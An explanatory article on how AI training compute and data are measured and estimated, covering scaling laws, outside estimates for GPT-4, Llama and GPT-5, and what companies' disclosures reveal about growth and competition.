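# What AI companies' reports of training compute and training data show about scaling and competition

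## What training compute and data measure, and how they are used as evidence

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers such as 3.14. Training compute counts total operations, not operations per second. Training data is the material the model learns from, most of it text. Developers measure it in tokens, the short pieces that software splits text into before the model processes it. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word.

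AI developers often keep secret how much compute and data they use to train their models, but sometimes they publish the figures, file them with a government or reveal them by accident. Outsiders collect the disclosed figures, estimate the rest, and draw conclusions about how fast AI is growing and which company is ahead.

### What a training run consumes

A large language model consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them. The parameters start at random values. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model processes a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A second calculation finds how to change each parameter to make the true next token more probable, and each parameter moves slightly in that direction. This cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. A single chip would take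 too long, so thousands share the work for days or months. A training run therefore uses chips, time and text. Developers often multiply the number of chips by the running time and report the result in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that in this second stage models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Much of the compute for this stage goes into producing the attempts, which a count of pretraining tokens doesn't include.

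Sources differ on which computation to include in a model's training compute. *Estimation*, the documentation for the research group Epoch AI's public database of AI models, lists compute for finetuning (later training on top of a pretrained model) separately from the main total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an expert study for the European Commission, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the deployed model's parameters, with a few defined exclusions. Two people could therefore correctly report different figures for the same model. Neither convention covers the experiments that came before the final training run that produced the released model.

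### Two ways to calculate training compute

For language models the standard shortcut is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The rule comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Learning from the token takes about four more operations per parameter because, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, each layer of the network needs two further calculations of roughly the same size. One calculates how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, and the other calculates how it depends on what the layer received from the layer before.

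Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula uses active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. If the invented model had a trillion parameters in total but used 100 billion per token, its training compute would still be 6 × 10^24 operations, and using the total would overstate it by a factor of ten. The formula's token count is the number of tokens processed in training, which can exceed the size of the dataset because a model may train on the same text more than once. Two passes over 5 trillion tokens take as much compute as one pass over 10 trillion.

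The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose the company has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the rating of an Nvidia H100. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and some of the work does not divide neatly among thousands of machines. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. At 35% utilisation, the cluster performs 7 × 10^18 operations per second and needs about 857,000 seconds to train the invented model, which is just under 10 days, or 4.8 million GPU-hours.

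Utilisation is usually the least certain input in this calculation, because companies rarely publish it. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates exactly but had to guess the utilisation could estimate anything from 5.1 × 10^24 to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The number format also matters, since a chip runs faster on less precise numbers. For one older medical model whose developers did not report the format, Epoch AI thinks the choice of format could change the estimate by a factor of four. It therefore prefers to count operations when it knows enough about the model.

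When both sets of facts are available, one method can be used to check the other, and Erben and colleagues list agreement between the two among the ways to verify a declared figure. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines for AI developers. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, developers may use either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

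### Scaling laws

Training compute and data interest people outside the companies mainly because of scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs and then use to predict how well a larger model will do.

They predict the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Each token's score is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it in advance, with the minus sign removed. The loss is the average score over a body of text. Lower is better, and zero would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1.

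Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along smooth curves as model size, data and compute grew. They found that when a developer divides a compute budget sensibly between model size and data, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times (2^20) the compute. These returns are poor, but their regularity was attractive because a company could train small models, extend the line, and know roughly what loss a huge run would reach before paying for it.

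The 2020 paper also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute means multiplying each by about 3.2. They attributed the earlier result partly to how Kaplan's group adjusted the size of the training steps. The group had used one fixed schedule regardless of how much data a run was meant to cover, which made training on less data look less effective than it was.

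They then tested their advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an existing one, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points higher than Gopher. Comparing the two models by training compute alone would not have revealed this difference.

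Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The A term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the B term is the loss added by its limited training data. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the results.

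Those constants turned out to be inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, which matches the 2022 paper's two other methods and the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. The 2022 team confirmed that the original software had stopped its search for the best constants too early, and rounding in the printed paper had added to the error.

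Here are both sets of constants and the losses they predict for the invented model and for a model with ten times its compute, with the increase split equally between size and data.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Loss, invented model | Loss, ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.85 | 1.80 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.93 | 1.89 |

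With the refitted constants, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 2%. This raises the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives the correct next token from 14.6% to 15.1%. The 2020 law predicted a larger fall, 11%, mainly because it has no floor on the loss. With the refitted constants, the floor, E, makes up nearly all of the invented model's predicted loss. Only 0.11 of the loss lies above E, and ten times the compute removes a third of that.

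The two rows also differ by 0.08 on the invented model, which is more than the change either row predicts from ten times the compute. There is reason for some scepticism about the absolute values. The invented model uses about 2,000 times as much compute as the largest of the fixed budgets that Hoffmann's team compared, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that choices in training setup and curve fitting can change the conclusions significantly, and that papers often leave out the details needed to check them.

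The recommended ratio of tokens to parameters seems more reliable than the loss values. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio barely changes with the compute budget when α and β are nearly equal, as they are in experiments.

A company may still have good reason to depart from the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The invented model has 100 tokens per parameter. A 20-to-1 model with the same training compute would have about 224 billion parameters and 4.5 trillion tokens. The refitted formula gives it a loss of 1.921 instead of 1.926, a tiny improvement, but it would cost more than twice as much to run each time a customer used it. So a high token count is not by itself evidence of a bigger training effort, since the developer may only have expected many customers.

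### Why loss is not usefulness

The formulas predict a model's loss, but people want a model that can do things like fix a program or answer a medical question, which the formulas do not predict. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this in 2020. They left it for later work to find out whether lower loss would bring better performance on language tasks, and warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

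Gopher and Chinchilla illustrate how loosely loss and exam scores are related. Based on their sizes and token counts, the refitted formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss is only 0.026 lower, or a little over 1%, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on the exam. Ten times the compute might therefore improve ability a great deal, even though the table shows only a 2% change in loss. The formula doesn't convert loss into ability, so researchers have had to measure that relationship separately for each benchmark.

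Reinforcement learning weakens the connection further, because it can change what a model does without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's models seem to be a striking example. In the loss figures that the company published in November 2026, GPT-4 differed little from GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. The blogger thezvi (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training and the move to models that reason at length before answering. He acknowledges that a change in how the company splits text into tokens may have distorted the comparison.

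Trends across the industry fit that reading. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when leading companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that these methods contributed to the speedup, but other changes that year could also explain it.

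### From a published figure to a claim about who is ahead

Concluding that a company is ahead because it reports using more training compute takes three inferences: from the reported figure to the true quantity, from that quantity to the model's capability, and from capability to the company's competitive position. Any one of these can be wrong even if the other two are right.

A reported figure may differ from the true quantity partly because of how it is defined. A company may report compute for pretraining only or for the final run only, or give total parameters when a reader needs active ones. When a company reports nothing, outsiders have to estimate, and their margins of error are wide. Epoch AI's "confident" estimates should be within a factor of 3 of the true value nine times out of ten, its "likely" estimates within a factor of 10, and its "speculative" estimates within a factor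 of 31. If the invented model's 6 × 10^24 FLOP were a "confident" outside estimate, the true value could be anywhere from 2 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. That range includes 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risks and places extra duties on its developer, so even a good estimate could not settle whether those duties apply.

Errors of this kind don't necessarily cancel out across companies. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train the company's Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

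When a developer reveals nothing about its chips, model size or data, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is public, then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's scores. This is reasonable if the model's developer trains about as efficiently as the others. But the method assumes the link between compute and capability that people often want to test with the estimates, and Epoch AI tells users to exclude such figures from any study of that link.

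Inferring a model's capability from its training compute and data relies on scaling laws, which describe what happens when a developer scales up the same method. But methods differ across companies and years. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on the same compute budget because it was trained with a higher ratio of tokens to parameters, and algorithmic progress has since let developers reach a given capability with less training compute. Token counts also don't measure data quality, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better data changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Erben and colleagues judge that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has weakened as companies have come to rely on text written by other models and on longer reasoning when a model answers. They still consider training compute the best proxy available before a model's release.

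A company's competitive position depends on more than having a capable model. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and so much cheaper to run, which would have mattered to a business even if the two had scored the same. A company also needs enough chips left over from training to serve its customers and try out new ideas. Its best model may not be public, either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) charts OpenAI loss data that includes an internal model alongside the released ones. A low compute figure is especially hard to read as a sign of strength or weakness, since it could reflect unusually efficient methods or an inability to get more chips.

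### Who uses the figures, and why companies publish or hide them

Forecasters were among the first to rely on such figures. An early OpenAI analysis had found that the compute behind leading models doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year. With about ten times as many data points, Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* found a doubling time closer to six months, or fourfold growth a year. Both analyses measured past growth, but people had used the faster rate to predict future growth. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks researchers to publish their compute routinely, partly so that others can tell how much of AI's improvement comes from scale and how much from new algorithms.

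Regulators want a measure they can obtain early, and developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, when there is no model to test. Erben and colleagues add that third parties, such as firms that rent out chips, could check the figure without seeing a company's secrets. They also say that compute tracks cost, so rules based on it fall on the developers with the most money. They suggest using a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, but advise against treating it as a fixed mark of dangerous ability.

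Compute figures appeal to investors because they can be used to estimate cost. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the invented model's final run would cost about $9.5 million. This estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and all the later training, but it is tempting to rely on because it is so concrete.

Competitors can learn the most from these figures. A competitor that knows a model's compute and tokens, and can see how good the model is, can work out how efficient the training methods were and whether they are worth trying to match. The companies cite this danger themselves. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the article in which OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's loss figures, concedes that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR access to internal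 evidence on how far AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then removed from the public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers.

Companies mostly give public-spirited reasons for publishing. Pachocki argues that the need for shared safety measures outweighs the disadvantage to OpenAI of publishing. When Anthropic released figures on how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it said that the public needed to see more of what goes on inside AI companies. These motives may well be sincere, but a company can also gain from looking thrifty, or from looking so well supplied that rivals can't catch up, and it chooses which figures to release and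 when. The published figures are therefore a poor sample of all training runs, and a company's silence is weak evidence about whether its own figure is high or low.

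## GPT-4 and Llama: figures withheld and figures published

OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. The appendix lists parameters, tokens and compute for versions with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. It also gives the calculation, which counts six operations per parameter per token and omits the attention operation, typically less than 10% of the total. For the largest version, the result is 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

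Google and its sister company DeepMind were about as open at the time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a paper on abilities that appear only in larger models, could therefore list GPT-3 in a table beside Google's LaMDA and PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. PaLM used the most compute, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times as much as GPT-3. The table has some errors, such as listing 325 billion training tokens for Gopher where Hoffmann and colleagues gave 300 billion, but errors of that size hardly matter when the models differ by factors of two to eight.

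### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, pretrained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

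The competitive reason is easy to follow, but OpenAI didn't explain how a compute figure could be dangerous. It may have meant that publishing the figure would speed up other developers, in which case the safety and competitive reasons overlap a good deal.

The GPT-4 Technical Report includes a scaling law, but its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on a body of internal code. It did this by extending a curve fitted to the losses of small models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems in part of HumanEval, a programming test. The report showed that loss was predictable over four orders of magnitude of compute, but readers could not tell from it whether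 OpenAI had used more compute than Google.

### Estimating GPT-4's compute from outside

Most outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute rely on a leak. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the cluster could have performed at most about 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 95 days. At a typical utilisation of 30–50%, the total would be 1.9 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies utilisation of about a third.

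Training compute can also be calculated from the leak's parameter and token counts. A repost of the leak, titled *GPT-4*, puts the training data at about 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats, and the model at more than ten times the size of GPT-3, or at least 1.75 trillion parameters. If GPT-4 used all of those parameters for every token, its training compute would be about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than six times Epoch AI's figure. The two calculations agree only if GPT-4 is a mixture of experts with roughly 270 billion active parameters. Even then, the agreement would be weak confirmation, because the figures for chips, days, parameters and tokens all come from the same leak.

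The leak's author also inferred a competitive weakness, arguing that OpenAI should have used twice as many tokens under the Chinchilla rule and so must have been struggling to find good data. That conclusion depends heavily on which parameters one counts. With 270 billion active parameters, 13 trillion tokens comes to 48 per parameter, well over the 20 that the rule recommends. The rule was also based on models that use all their parameters for every token, so it provides little evidence either way about a mixture of experts.

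Reports from another company, the start-up Inflection, give one clue to GPT-4's compute. Inflection reported that it had trained Inflection-2 with 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and later that Inflection-2.5 had taken 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5, the newer and better model, took at least as much compute as Inflection-2. If so, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the estimate from the leak. However, Inflection may also have based its figure for GPT-4's compute on the leak.

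Epoch AI uses GPT-4, whose training compute is estimated at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, as its example of a "speculative" estimate, the grade with an error factor of 31. Taken literally, that factor gives a range from 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice GPT-3's compute, to 6.5 × 10^26. The range is probably too wide for compute alone, because the grade describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and dataset size. The notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart built on Epoch AI's data, mention a detailed leak as a possible basis for a "likely" estimate, which has an error factor of ten. If the leak is genuine, an error much larger than a factor of two seems unlikely. Otherwise, little besides GPT-4's performance supports the estimate.

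For several later models, outsiders can estimate training compute only from benchmark performance. Epoch AI estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, by fitting a curve of score against compute for each benchmark and taking the median result. It included only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because older models needed more compute for the same score and would have distorted the curves.

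Epoch AI tested the method on models whose training compute it already knew, leaving each model out of the fit when estimating its compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error in the published examples was for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train but was estimated at 4.6 × 10^24. The method tends to overestimate compute for unusually efficient models because it attributes their good scores to compute. That would fit Anthropic's later statement that public estimates for its models were too high, since Epoch AI based several of its figures for Claude models on benchmark scores.

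GPT-4's estimated compute has become a unit of measurement despite the uncertainty. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, used it to count how many such runs a data centre could complete in a month, and expected one site in Wisconsin to reach over 225 a month by the end of 2027. An error in the GPT-4 figure would change these counts but not comparisons between data centres, because it would affect every count in the same proportion.

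### Checking Llama 3.1

Meta took the opposite approach with Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024 for anyone to download. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining compute. The model is not a mixture of experts, so it uses all its parameters for every token. The standard formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, which rounds to the published figure.

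The hardware figures provide a second check. Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips, and in the main configuration each performed about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a utilisation of 41%. At that rate the run needs 26 million GPU-hours, or about 67 days on the full cluster. Meta's model card, a short fact sheet that accompanies the download, reports 30.8 million GPU-hours for the 405B model, 17% more. Idle time could explain some of the difference, because chips still add to the GPU-hours while engineers restart a run, and the paper lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs alone. The card's total may also include later training. Utilisation averages about 35% over all the reported hours, a little below the 38–43% in the paper.

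An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed the usual 30–50% utilisation would have estimated 3.3 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The correct figure falls within that range, so hardware estimates can work well when the inputs are accurate.

Meta also published the scaling law it used to choose the model's size. It trained small models on budgets of 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, found the best size for each budget, and extended the trend to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The result was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio. However, the formula gives about 10.5 trillion tokens with the two constants Meta printed, and rounding explains only part of the difference. The discrepancy probably made little difference to the model, because Meta found that at large budgets, small shifts between size and data barely change the loss. The GPT-4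 report doesn't include the figures outsiders would need to make a similar check.

Two companies that train on identical text can report different token counts, because they may split the text differently. Meta reported about 15 trillion tokens of training data for Llama 3 and 1.8 trillion for Llama 2, an 8.3-fold increase. But it had also changed how it split text, which raised the average English token from 3.17 to 3.94 characters. Measured in characters, the increase is about tenfold, if the English sample is representative. The Llama 3 paper breaks the data down by type (half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual) but describes only in general terms where Meta got it.

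Llama 3.1 405B used about 1.8 times GPT-4's estimated training compute and came out 16 months later. It scored 87.3% on the MMLU exam, compared with 85.1% for a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and 89.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta's figures were sound, but they didn't show that it was ahead, since it had roughly caught up with GPT-4 while its competitors were releasing better models.

### Llama 4: more tokens, less compute

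Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* points out that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Meta did publish a model card, which lists about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. Both counts are well above the 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B, so on token counts alone Llama 4 looks like a much bigger training effort.

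It was much smaller. Both models are mixtures of experts with 17 billion active parameters, less than a twentieth of the 405 billion in Llama 3.1. The table's compute figures come from the standard formula, and its GPU-hours come from Meta's model cards.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.8 million |
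| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | about 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 5.0 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | about 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.4 million |

Meta trained Scout on two and a half times as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B, with about a ninth of the compute. Scout still took about a sixth of the GPU-hours, because Meta got fewer useful operations from each GPU-hour. The implied utilisation is around 23% for Scout and 26% for Maverick. This is below the usual range but plausible, because mixtures of experts are harder to run efficiently.

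Meta trained Maverick partly on the outputs of a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, but Maverick's GPU-hours don't include the compute used to train Behemoth. There is no settled rule about whether they should.

Epoch AI put Behemoth's training compute at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a preliminary estimate made while Meta was still training the model. That is 2.5 times the estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI later said Behemoth used more than three times as much compute as GPT-4, which doesn't quite match its own list, but added that models like Behemoth didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models on benchmarks.

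The extra data failed to strengthen Meta's position for at least two reasons. Meta used it to train Scout and Maverick, small models that are cheap to run, and competitors had meanwhile found a better use for additional compute in reinforcement learning. Data quality may have been a third problem, but it's hard to tell without a technical report.

### The trend in frontier training compute

Epoch AI collects figures like these in a database of more than 3,700 models, going back to the 1950s. It marks a model as notable if it improved on the state of the art, was highly cited or historically significant, had over a million monthly users, or cost over a million dollars to train. Epoch AI uses the developer's figure for training compute if there is one, and otherwise estimates it from parameters and data, hardware, benchmark scores or cost. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had little more than comments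 from Anthropic that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", and estimated that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

Our World in Data, a research publisher that charts the database, counted 1,102 notable models in December 2026 and found that their training compute had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. For frontier language models alone, Epoch AI estimates growth of about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic may be absent because its models took less compute, or only because nobody has a usable estimate for its largest ones.

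Growth in OpenAI's training compute may have slowed in the past few years, but the estimates are too rough to be sure. Compute rose about 67-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or 4.4-fold a year. It rose 45-fold in the 42 months from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, or threefold a year. But if the Astra figure were wrong by a factor of ten, the second rate could be as low as 1.5-fold or as high as 5.7-fold a year.

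A trend fitted to hundreds of models is more reliable than one drawn through two points, because random errors tend to cancel. A constant bias doesn't change the growth rate, even if every estimate is twice the true value, but a bias that grows over time does. As training methods improve, newer models reach a given benchmark score with less compute, so estimates based on those scores increasingly overstate compute unless the comparison models are equally recent. Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from benchmark scores for this reason.

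Benchmark scores are a poor guide to the training compute of reasoning models, which do better partly because they use more compute when answering. Epoch AI gave no number for OpenAI's o1 and o3. In its 2025 list of 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, it rates nine estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

By late 2026 the gaps had become worse. About half of the notable models had no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, charted the leading models over time and found that companies had reported the compute of none of them. Nearly all those from the past year lacked even a rough estimate. The published trend is therefore least reliable for recent models, which people most want to compare.

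Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) argue in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that companies should have to publish training compute. Like Epoch AI, they want outsiders to be able to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, because the balance between the two affects how fast AI can advance. Shortages of chips and electricity could slow the growth of compute, but better methods face fewer such limits. A commenter on another article by Ritchie objected that companies count FLOP in different ways and that an operation on an older chip isn't worth the same as one on a newer chip. The objection is fair, but these differences are probably smaller than the errors in current estimates, which can be off by a factor of 30 or more.

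### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Before GPT-5, each new GPT model had taken more training compute than the last, with roughly a hundredfold increase from one whole-numbered version to the next. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke this pattern. The exact amounts are uncertain, and the comparison covers only the final training run.

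Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute vary by more than a factor of three. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times GPT-4's, but other evidence suggests a higher figure. In an interview quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes about the model, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the company had been aiming for "another 10x jump" and had needed to connect several clusters because no single one was large enough. Ten times GPT-4's estimated compute would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. According to the same notes, OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, which probably reflects a larger model.

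Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing and took it as evidence that scaling had stopped working. The blogger tmychow tested this in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, using Meta's published figures. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so improvements in method should explain little of the difference between them. He used them to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with compute, and found that GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as a tenfold increase would predict. This is a clever way to interpret a closed model with open figures, but it assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI's lower estimate can't settle whether that is right, because it comes from the same scores he was trying to explain.

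Epoch AI explains GPT-5 partly by changes in the training that follows pretraining. Until about September 2024, pretraining most language models took a hundred times as much compute as all later training. New methods for training reasoning models then made the later stages far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its hypothetical example, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further, the new methods might match its performance for $20 million and $2 million.

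That explains why a smaller run was attractive, but OpenAI could still have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because larger models need longer and more expensive experiments, suitable training tasks take time to design, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to customers, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

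Transformer puts more weight on a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and customers. The two accounts are compatible but not independent, since Transformer relied on Epoch AI for much of its evidence.

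Despite GPT-5's smaller final run, Epoch AI thinks that developing it probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. It estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also found dramatic gains on the prominent benchmarks of the day both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-4 took about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3, while GPT-5 took less than ten times as much as GPT-4, if GPT-4.5 took ten times as much as GPT-4 and GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5.

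Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of at the time. A ranking of companies by training compute in the summer of 2025 would have put xAI well ahead, but Transformer reports that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that compute for reasoning training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and further growth would then require larger runs. Its estimate for GPT-6 Astra seems to confirm this, at about 15 times its figure for GPT-4.5, or four to five times the higher estimate. But the forecast and the estimates come from the same organisation, and OpenAI has not published the true values.

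### Who still reports, and what is missing

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Nine are about compute, including how much the final training run used, the total with experiments counted, the hardware and the energy. Others are about the size, sources and composition of the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

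Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) applied stricter criteria to several questions and added companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which tied for the lowest score at 14. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed that it used 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP to train its main model. In 2025 it gave no figure, even though it was still among the three highest scorers. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Among the six companies that the index has covered in every edition, these two ranked first and second in 2023 but were the bottom two by 2025.

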